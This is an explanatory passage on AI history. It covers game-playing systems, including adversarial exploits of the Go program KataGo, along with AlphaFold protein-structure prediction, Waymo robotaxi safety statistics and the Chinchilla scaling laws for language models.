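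Some of these limits have loosened. DeepMind's MuZero, announced in 2019, learned to predict the consequences of moves instead of being given the rules to use in its search. But it still trained on a vast number of games, and in each a computer enforced the rules and recorded the result.

The methods were also used outside games. After the match with Lee Sedol, Google hoped that such techniques would eventually help with problems from climate change to diagnosing disease. The clearest successes came in mathematics and computing. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) by playing a single-player game that gave better scores for using fewer multiplications. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a method with 47 multiplications, where the best known method had needed 49.

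A year later AlphaDev played a similar game with processor instructions. It found shorter routines for sorting very short lists, and the maintainers of a widely used programming library adopted them. Far more people unknowingly rely on those routines than used AlphaGo.

In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaProof was an early example of combining AlphaZero's style of learning with a language model.

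All three systems worked on problems with exact rules and automatic scoring. They extend the range of suitable tasks well beyond board games, but no closer to work on contracts.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Even in Go, where all the conditions hold, self-play leaves programs with weaknesses. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against top professionals but often mishandled ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

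Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such gaps in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the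 game, often until a move or so before the capture.

The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human level. More search helped KataGo only a little. With 10 million simulated positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by exploiting a weakness in the program's play. People can exploit the same weakness without a computer. One member of the team, a strong player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

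Several attempts to repair the weakness have failed. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against a version that had this protection. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences:

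- **Training on known traps.** A new adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a larger ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final program reliably beat every earlier adversary. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of its games at a moderate level of search.
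- **A different architecture.** Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the convolutional design was to blame. The new program played at professional level and fell for the same trap.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since it persisted after a change of architecture. A program that only plays opponents like itself is unlikely to learn how to handle positions that those opponents never create. Self-play with regret minimisation gives a theoretical guarantee against exploitation in two-player games, but Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to scale to games as large as Go.

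These programs are therefore superhuman against opponents who are trying to play well. Their advantage is still large. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that no professional had won a series against such a program until July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo.

But Shin began each game with two extra stones. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that top players can no longer compete on even terms. The two stones were worth a lead of about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a match report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. He still lost the first game before winning the next two.

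The world's best player needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by ordinary play, while a much weaker player who knew the trick could give KataGo nine stones and still win. A high average level of play is a poor guide to how badly a program can fail. In Go such a failure is embarrassing at most, but a buyer who wanted similar software to trade shares or control a vehicle would have to take the risk seriously.

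### Who could use such a program?

The obvious users of Go programs are people who play Go. Wang and colleagues note that many enthusiasts and professionals use KataGo to practise against and to analyse their games. Go Magic says that AI has strongly influenced Shin's play. Researchers use KataGo too. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position using KataGo's predictions of who will control each part of the board.

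Players value the programs' analysis but have little reason to pay much for it, because KataGo and Stockfish are open-source and free to download. A stronger program would be worth little more to most amateurs, who already lose every game to the free ones. AlphaGo's match created some demand, but mainly for Go itself. Google reported a surge in sales of Go boards in South Korea and a spike in American searches for the rules.

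A poker program can make money, but mostly for people who would use it to cheat. Brown and Sandholm withheld Pluribus's code because people play poker for money. Facebook had no immediate plans for the program, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

The underlying methods had some commercial prospects. Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table* describes two companies founded by Tuomas Sandholm that hold exclusive licences to technology from his laboratory. One applies it to poker, other games, business and medicine, and the other to defence and intelligence. Clients in these fields might pay well for help with an auction, a pricing decision or a military plan. But before a program can search for a good strategy, someone has to decide who the players are, what each of them can do and know, and how to score the outcome. This takes skill, and much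 of the work has to be redone for each new problem. A specialist business can do it for a few large clients, but such a service is hard to sell to millions of people who each want help with something different.

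## How did protein-structure prediction and self-driving cars succeed, and whom did they reach?

AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured, and Waymo's driver learned largely from recorded driving. Neither could learn as AlphaZero did, because no program exactly simulates a folding protein or a city street. Both became useful services, but predicted protein structures are directly useful mainly to biologists, and robotaxis serve only the places where companies operate them.

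### The protein problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Drug designers, for example, look for molecules that fit a pocket on a protein's surface.

Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply, but measuring its shape can take months or years. By 2021 they had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). For human proteins, the measured shapes covered only 17% of the amino acids (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). Simulating the physics of folding takes too much computing even for medium-sized proteins.

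### How AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins, mostly from other species. It lines them up in a table with one protein per row and one position in the chain per column. The table contains clues about which positions touch in the folded protein, because a change at one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. Suppose that positions 12 and 57 each have a positive charge in half of 100 related proteins and a negative charge in the rest. If the two positions varied independently, they would have opposite charges in about 50 of the proteins. If they have opposite charges in 95, they may well touch. Shared ancestry can produce similar patterns, so the network has to learn which ones indicate contact.

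The network also keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions, and passes both tables through 48 blocks of layers. Each block uses attention, the transformer's main operation, to relate positions in the chain much as the translation network related words.

AlphaFold 2, though, adds a number from the pair table to each score before converting the scores into weights. In the translation example, scores of 2 and 0 gave "animal" a weight of 0.88 and "street" 0.12. Suppose the scores were instead for two positions in a protein, and the pair table added 3 to the second score because that position probably lies nearby. The scores would become 2 and 3, and the weights 0.27 and 0.73.

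The blocks also update the pair table, partly by considering positions in threes. If A is 5 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A and C can be at most 10 units apart. Using a third position to update each pair helps the network learn distances that fit together in a single shape.

The next part of the network turns these tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and all the pieces start at the same point. Another attention mechanism, which accounts for distances in space, helps determine how to move and turn each piece. The pieces don't have to stay joined while they move, so the network can correct one part of the chain without rearranging the rest. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its results back through the whole network, usually three times.

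Finally, the network gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurate the predicted structure is around it. In a test on 10,795 newer protein chains, average confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. Biologists can therefore use the score to judge which parts of a prediction to trust, although it is sometimes wrong.

Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on measured structures and used it to predict about 350,000 more. They then trained a new network on both the measured structures and the more confident predictions. They also hid or changed random amino acids in the table of related proteins and trained the network to restore them, much as Google had trained BERT, an early language model, to fill in missing words.

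AlphaFold 2 therefore shares its main operation and one of its training exercises with language models. But attention mechanisms alone don't explain its accuracy. When Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the design, they found that many contributed.

### Accuracy, and what biologists did with it

Since 1994 researchers have tested methods for predicting protein structure in a contest called CASP. Entrants predict structures from protein sequences before laboratories publish the measured structures, and independent assessors compare the two. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved only slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and methods still could not accurately predict the structures of difficult proteins.

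At the CASP14 contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 on the contest's summed score, and the runner-up got 92.1.

The error figure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure, which makes every method look more accurate. The result also held outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative among the training structures. These were whole chains, which are harder to predict than the separate sections used for the contest figure.

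AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when its search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it is much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein. It also predicts the structure most likely to appear in the public archive of measured structures, but many proteins switch between several shapes as they work.

Predicting the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics chip, plus the time for the database search. This speed made it practical to predict structures in bulk. DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory opened a free database in July 2021 and expanded it a year later to more than 200 million predicted structures. Biologists could then look up predicted structures for most known proteins without running the program.

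AlphaFold's developers won a Lasker Award, a leading prize in medicine, in 2023. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) stresses that their work built on decades of laboratory measurements. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who received half of it for designing new proteins.

AlphaFold 3, published in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It keeps a simplified version of its predecessor's attention-based core but produces the atoms' coordinates with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness step by step. Image generators also use diffusion.

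The change also brought new errors. AlphaFold 3 sometimes makes atoms overlap, produces the mirror image of part of a molecule, or predicts an orderly structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. Like its predecessor, it predicts static structures instead of movement.

Later systems have moved closer to drug design. Boltz-2, a free model released in June 2025, also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. In February 2026 DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a more accurate successor to AlphaFold 3, which it reserves for its own drug projects and its partners.

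### From a desert race to city streets

In 2005 Stanley drove 132 miles through desert in just under seven hours. The race organisers supplied the route as a list of coordinates, and the course had no pedestrians, traffic lights or ordinary traffic. Google began its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanley's team. The project later became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

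Driving software has usually divided the work into sensing, mapping, prediction and planning. Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked van.

**Sensing.** Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. If a pulse returns from the cyclist after 0.27 millionths of a second, the cyclist is about 40 metres away. Radar measures speed. Neural networks combine these measurements with camera images to identify the cyclist and the van. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, Waymo's 2026 system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with a combined range of about 500 metres, more than 20 times that of Stanley's lasers.

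Waymo maps a city's streets before it offers rides there. The car finds its exact position by comparing what it senses with the stored map, which also shows lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. The live sensors still have to detect anything that has changed, such as roadworks.

**Prediction.** A neural network estimates what each road user might do next. It might give the cyclist a 70% chance of swinging out around the van and a 30% chance of stopping. In 2023 Waymo researchers published MotionLM, a prediction model that represents movements as a series of small steps and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word.

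**Planning.** The software compares possible actions. In a simplified version, overtaking might earn 3 points for saving time but lose 100 if the cyclist swings out. With a 70% chance of that, overtaking has an expected score of 3 − 0.7 × 100 = −67. If waiting scores 0, the software would wait. Even a 5% chance would make overtaking the worse choice.

Self-driving cars have for years relied on deep learning for sensing and prediction, but engineers used to write much of the planning software by hand. Waymo now uses learned models for planning too, and separate software checks proposed paths before the car follows them.

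This system now includes models derived from language models, but they don't run it alone. In October 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini. It took camera images and written instructions and produced the car's future path as text. EMMA could handle only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

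In December 2025 Waymo described a different design for the software that actually drives its cars. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a second, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the second network can indicate that the car should take another route even though the lane is physically clear. Waymo did not make clear how often this network changes what a car does. The company made most of its early progress before the network was available, and its cars were already carrying passengers without a driver in 2020.

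### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Waymo's researchers estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, in the same places and at the same times. Timing matters because human crash rates rise sharply after midnight, and Waymo's cars do about four times as large a share of their driving overnight as people do (Awan 2026, *Waymo research*). Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than the estimate for human drivers, and that 53% of the difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

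Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They read the reports that companies must file about crashes of automated cars and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, 159 met this test, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver. They compared these 64 with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways from both groups.

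The table sets their results beside Waymo's more recent figures. Rates are crashes per million miles.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | All that people would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | With an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
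| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | With an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | With an airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury rates in Waymo's comparison are more than twice those in the IIHS comparison, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. One reason is that Waymo counts every alleged injury to anyone in a crash involving its cars. For human drivers, it gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive and adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported. Without that allowance, its cars' injury rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%. The choice of area matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's estimate of the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles and the IIHS rate, which covers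 a wider urban area, is 1.27. But Waymo's cars have much lower injury rates than human drivers in both comparisons.

Critics have raised several other objections:

- **Empty cars.** A car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of serious-enough driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the share to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved empty cars. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as crashes of occupied cars did, Waymo's rate of crashes with an injury or unknown severity would be about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Empty cars also cannot explain why Waymo has fewer crashes of all kinds.
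- **Easy roads.** Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Neither side's mileage could be divided by speed limit, so the study cannot correct for this.
- **A low standard.** The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing ordinary driving, but it does not show that Waymo's cars drive better than a careful, sober person.
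- **Too few fatal crashes.** Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about one, so it means little that Waymo had none.

All of these comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo reports itself, and they apply only to Waymo. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a freely available driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average. Tesla publishes favourable crash figures for its assisted driving, but *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that a person supervises the car, so the figures measure the human and the software together.

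There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than average drivers in the same cities. It is still uncertain whether this holds for fatal crashes, for other companies' cars, or in unfamiliar places.

### Two crashes that ended programmes

In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver on board hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber stopped its tests, and it sold its self-driving division two years later.

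Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main American rival in 2023. That October, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them along the road as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and the company halted driverless operations across the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

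Cruise did not publish enough mileage for a fair comparison with Waymo. Even a good average safety record would not have secured its permit, because regulators can withdraw a permit after one crash if they doubt a company's software or its account of events.

In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo also suspended service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

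### How many people can a robotaxi reach?

Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 a week in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. In September 2026 it gave 1.53 million rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there.

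Fleet estimates give a rough idea of the number of Waymo rides nationwide. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of at least 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and about 1,500 elsewhere. California's rides work out to about 24 per car per day. If cars elsewhere are equally busy, Waymo gives about 600,000 rides a week, or 2.6 million a month. The four million a month in the title, which Herger poses as a question, would require more than 50 rides a day from each car outside California, so it is probably too high unless the fleet is much larger than Bloomberg estimates.

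*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxi service was open in 14 cities by September. In October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage across five areas it already served, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

Dallas shows why expansion takes time. Waymo began carrying people from a waiting list there in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. By then it had carried nearly 150,000 people, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It was still testing at one of the city's airports and had not begun driverless tests on the city's freeways.

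Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has 100 cars in Dallas, so each car had served about 1,500 people in half a year. At that rate, Waymo's whole fleet of about 3,600 cars would reach some 5.4 million. More than half of American adults, roughly 150 million people, were using generative AI by early 2026. Reaching that many in half a year would take about 100,000 robotaxis, nearly 30 times the current fleet. The calculation is crude, since Dallas's fleet probably grew during those months and each car picks up new riders over time. But a robotaxi company has to buy, park, charge and clean every extra car, and get permission wherever it operates.

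AlphaFold faces a different limit, which is that most people have no reason to look up a protein and would not know what to do with its structure. Another user costs almost nothing, and anyone with a web browser can look up a structure for free. In 2024, a little over three years after AlphaFold 2's release, the Nobel committee said that more than two million people in 190 countries had used it, a very large number for a specialist tool. Most people may one day take a medicine that AlphaFold helped researchers to find, probably without knowing it.

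### Does limited reach explain the smaller public attention?

Limited public access cannot fully explain why earlier systems drew less attention than large language models. Almost nobody could use AlphaGo in 2016, yet tens of millions of people watched it play. Uber and Cruise had small fleets, but their crashes made headlines around the world. Teoh and colleagues note that such incidents often attract substantial public attention, though they may not be typical of how the cars drive.

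The timing of ChatGPT's coverage is also hard to explain by the number of users alone. Coverage jumped four days after the launch, a day before OpenAI's chief executive announced that the program had reached one million users. AlphaFold passed one million users without a comparable surge in coverage, and Waymo almost certainly has too.

Reach is better at explaining why public attention lasted. Searches about AI spiked during AlphaGo's match, which had a fixed end. Coverage of ChatGPT was still growing months after its launch, while more people were trying it and finding new things to write about. But the coverage also brought in users, so the two trends alone are not enough to determine how much of the growth in coverage came from people using ChatGPT themselves.

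Most of AlphaFold's early users were researchers, and in May 2023 a reporter who wanted to ride in a Waymo car generally had to travel to Phoenix or San Francisco. A reporter in almost any city could try ChatGPT the day it came out and test it on a subject they knew.

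## Why did language models gain so much from scale?

ChatGPT had learned from text about almost every subject, so a reporter could test it on one they knew. Larger language models trained on more text got better at many tasks at once. Board-game programs also improve predictably with more computing power, but each one improves only at its own game.

### One training task that contains many others

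Predicting the next word sounds like a narrow skill, but what it takes depends on the text.

| Text so far | Likely next word or words | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | A fact |
| 17 + 25 = | 42 | Arithmetic |
| "Good morning" in French is | bonjour | Translation |
| The cat pushed the glass off the table, and it | broke | Knowledge of how objects behave |

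Training reduces the network's average error over all the text, without specifying which skill each example needs. Once the network has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, more of its remaining errors involve facts, calculation or reasoning, so it can reduce its average error further only by getting better at those.

The supply of examples is also huge. The 2017 transformer learned English-to-German translation from about 4.5 million pairs of sentences, each of which needed a translator. AlphaFold 2 had only about 100,000 measured protein shapes to learn from. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and almost every token was an example because the model had to predict it from the text before it.

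This text was varied as well as plentiful. For a later model called Chinchilla, DeepMind took 45% of the training text from a broad collection of web pages, 30% from books, 10% from news and 4% from computer code. Most of the rest came from a second web collection.

The drawback is that the model learns to predict whatever somebody wrote, true or not, so it picks up common misconceptions along with facts. This is one reason developers train it further before release.

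### Training on every word at once

Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they updated a running summary after each word. They therefore could not process the 500th word until they had processed the 499th. Graphics chips are fast because they do thousands of similar calculations at once, and a long chain of dependent steps leaves much of that capacity idle. Developers could process several texts in parallel, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that memory limits this when the texts are long.

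A transformer layer processes all the positions in a text at once. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, a recurrent layer needs about 1,000 sequential steps, while a transformer layer needs a small fixed number. During training the whole passage is already known, and the network blocks each position from using later ones. One pass therefore produces 999 training predictions from a 1,000-token passage, one for each token after the first.

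The drawback is that the transformer compares every pair of positions, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons. For ordinary sentences, this takes little computation. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that a transformer layer does less work than a recurrent one whenever the text has fewer tokens than the network uses numbers to represent each token. Their smaller network used 512 numbers per token, so a 50-token sentence needed roughly a tenth of the work it would in a recurrent layer.

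The larger network in "Attention Is All You Need" was trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The group of networks with the best earlier English-to-German result had used more than three times as many. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens in a text at once. It mostly loses this advantage when it writes, because it has to choose each token before it can predict the next one.

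### A formula for the returns to scale

Researchers measure a language model's error as its loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss:

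L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can always guess what a person will write next. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

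Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

The team tested its results by building Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

- Size term: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083
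- Training term: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163
- Predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

The table compares this with Gopher, DeepMind's earlier language model, and with two imaginary models that have ten times as many parameters as Chinchilla. The last column uses a corrected version of the fit, explained below.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss, published fit | Loss, corrected fit |
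|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times larger, same text | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Ten times larger, ten times the text | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |

On the published fit, a hundred times Chinchilla's compute halves the avoidable part of the loss, which is everything above E. The typical probability of the right token rises only from about 14% to 16%, but even a perfect model would reach only about 18%. Returns to scale are predictable but diminish steeply, since each further halving takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much compute, depending on the fit.

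The formula also helps developers decide how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. An earlier scaling law, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, implied that developers with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed that advice, and GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow equally, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher and a quarter of its parameters, and it did better on almost every test. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the better balance improved models as much as having 1.75 to 4 times as much compute would have.

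### Corrections to the fit

Chinchilla's published constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a graph, then refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. One of Chinchilla's lead developers confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding also introduced error. Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the training term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

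The original fit implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, which contradicted the team's two other methods and the design of Chinchilla. The corrected fit gives about 20, which is consistent with all three.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the sizes reported for the original models differ by up to 15% from those given by a standard formula, but the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in another of the original methods, so the precise ratio may still be revised. The broader result, that loss falls smoothly as model size and the amount of text grow, does not depend on the precise ratio.

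The ratio is also best only for minimizing training compute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. On the corrected fit, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with 2.6 times as much text and about 30% more training compute. It would then need about half as much compute to run. This saving would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, so a company with many users has good reason to train a smaller model for longer.

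### What lower loss leaves open

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so developers cannot use the formula to predict which tasks a better model will do well. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that error falls with compute according to a power law, which experiments can test. The second is that new abilities unexpectedly appear as error falls. They argue that experiments cannot refute the second claim, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

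Steady progress can look sudden on a test that scores only the final answer. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

GPT-3 was the first widely noticed sign that scale could produce a general-purpose model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports OpenAI's tests of versions of different sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier model it lists. The researchers gave each model an instruction alone, an instruction with one worked example, or as many examples as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100, without changing its weights for any task. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with size, and it rose faster when the models had examples. Larger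 models were better at working out a new task from a few examples, although nobody had trained them specifically to do that.

Many observers had expected the gains to run out before GPT-3, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written in response to that model. Forecasters were still too cautious in 2021, when a group of them predicted that the best score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, would be 57% in June 2022 and 63% a year later. Random guessing scores 25%, and GPT-3 had scored 44%. Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022.

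Even then, the gains were uneven. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects but did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On five tests of common sense, it scored between 8 and 32 percentage points below the best models trained for each test. General-purpose models in 2022 could attempt far more tasks than specialized models, but often did worse on the tasks those models were trained for.

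### Board games scale too

Machine-learning systems outside language also gain from scale. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks ranged from a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Training them all took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

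Playing strength rose steadily with compute. Each tenfold increase added about 500 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. A program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games. Jones could predict results on large boards from experiments on small ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for the board games Connect Four and Pentago, where strength grew predictably with the size of the network.

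Hex differs from text in two ways. A program that plays Hex perfectly cannot improve, and Jones's best programs reached that level on every board. Learning perfect play also took about seven times as much compute with each additional row and column. Text has a limit too (the constant E), but Chinchilla was not close enough to it for progress to stop.

The other difference, which matters more here, is that extra compute made a Hex program better only at Hex, but made a language model better at translation, programming and exams all at once, because its training text contained examples of each. A developer could therefore spread the cost of one training run over many uses, while AlphaZero's developers had to pay for a new run for every game.

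Some single-purpose systems also could not scale as far. AlphaZero could generate as many games as DeepMind would pay for, but adding chips could not produce new measurements of protein structures.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Since 2024 developers have added a second kind of training that resembles AlphaZero's. They give a language model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the model succeeds in two of eight attempts at a problem, for an average of 0.25. In one common method, training makes each successful attempt more likely in proportion to 0.75, the amount by which it beat the average, and each failure less likely in proportion to 0.25. Over many problems, the model learns ways of working that tend to reach correct answers.

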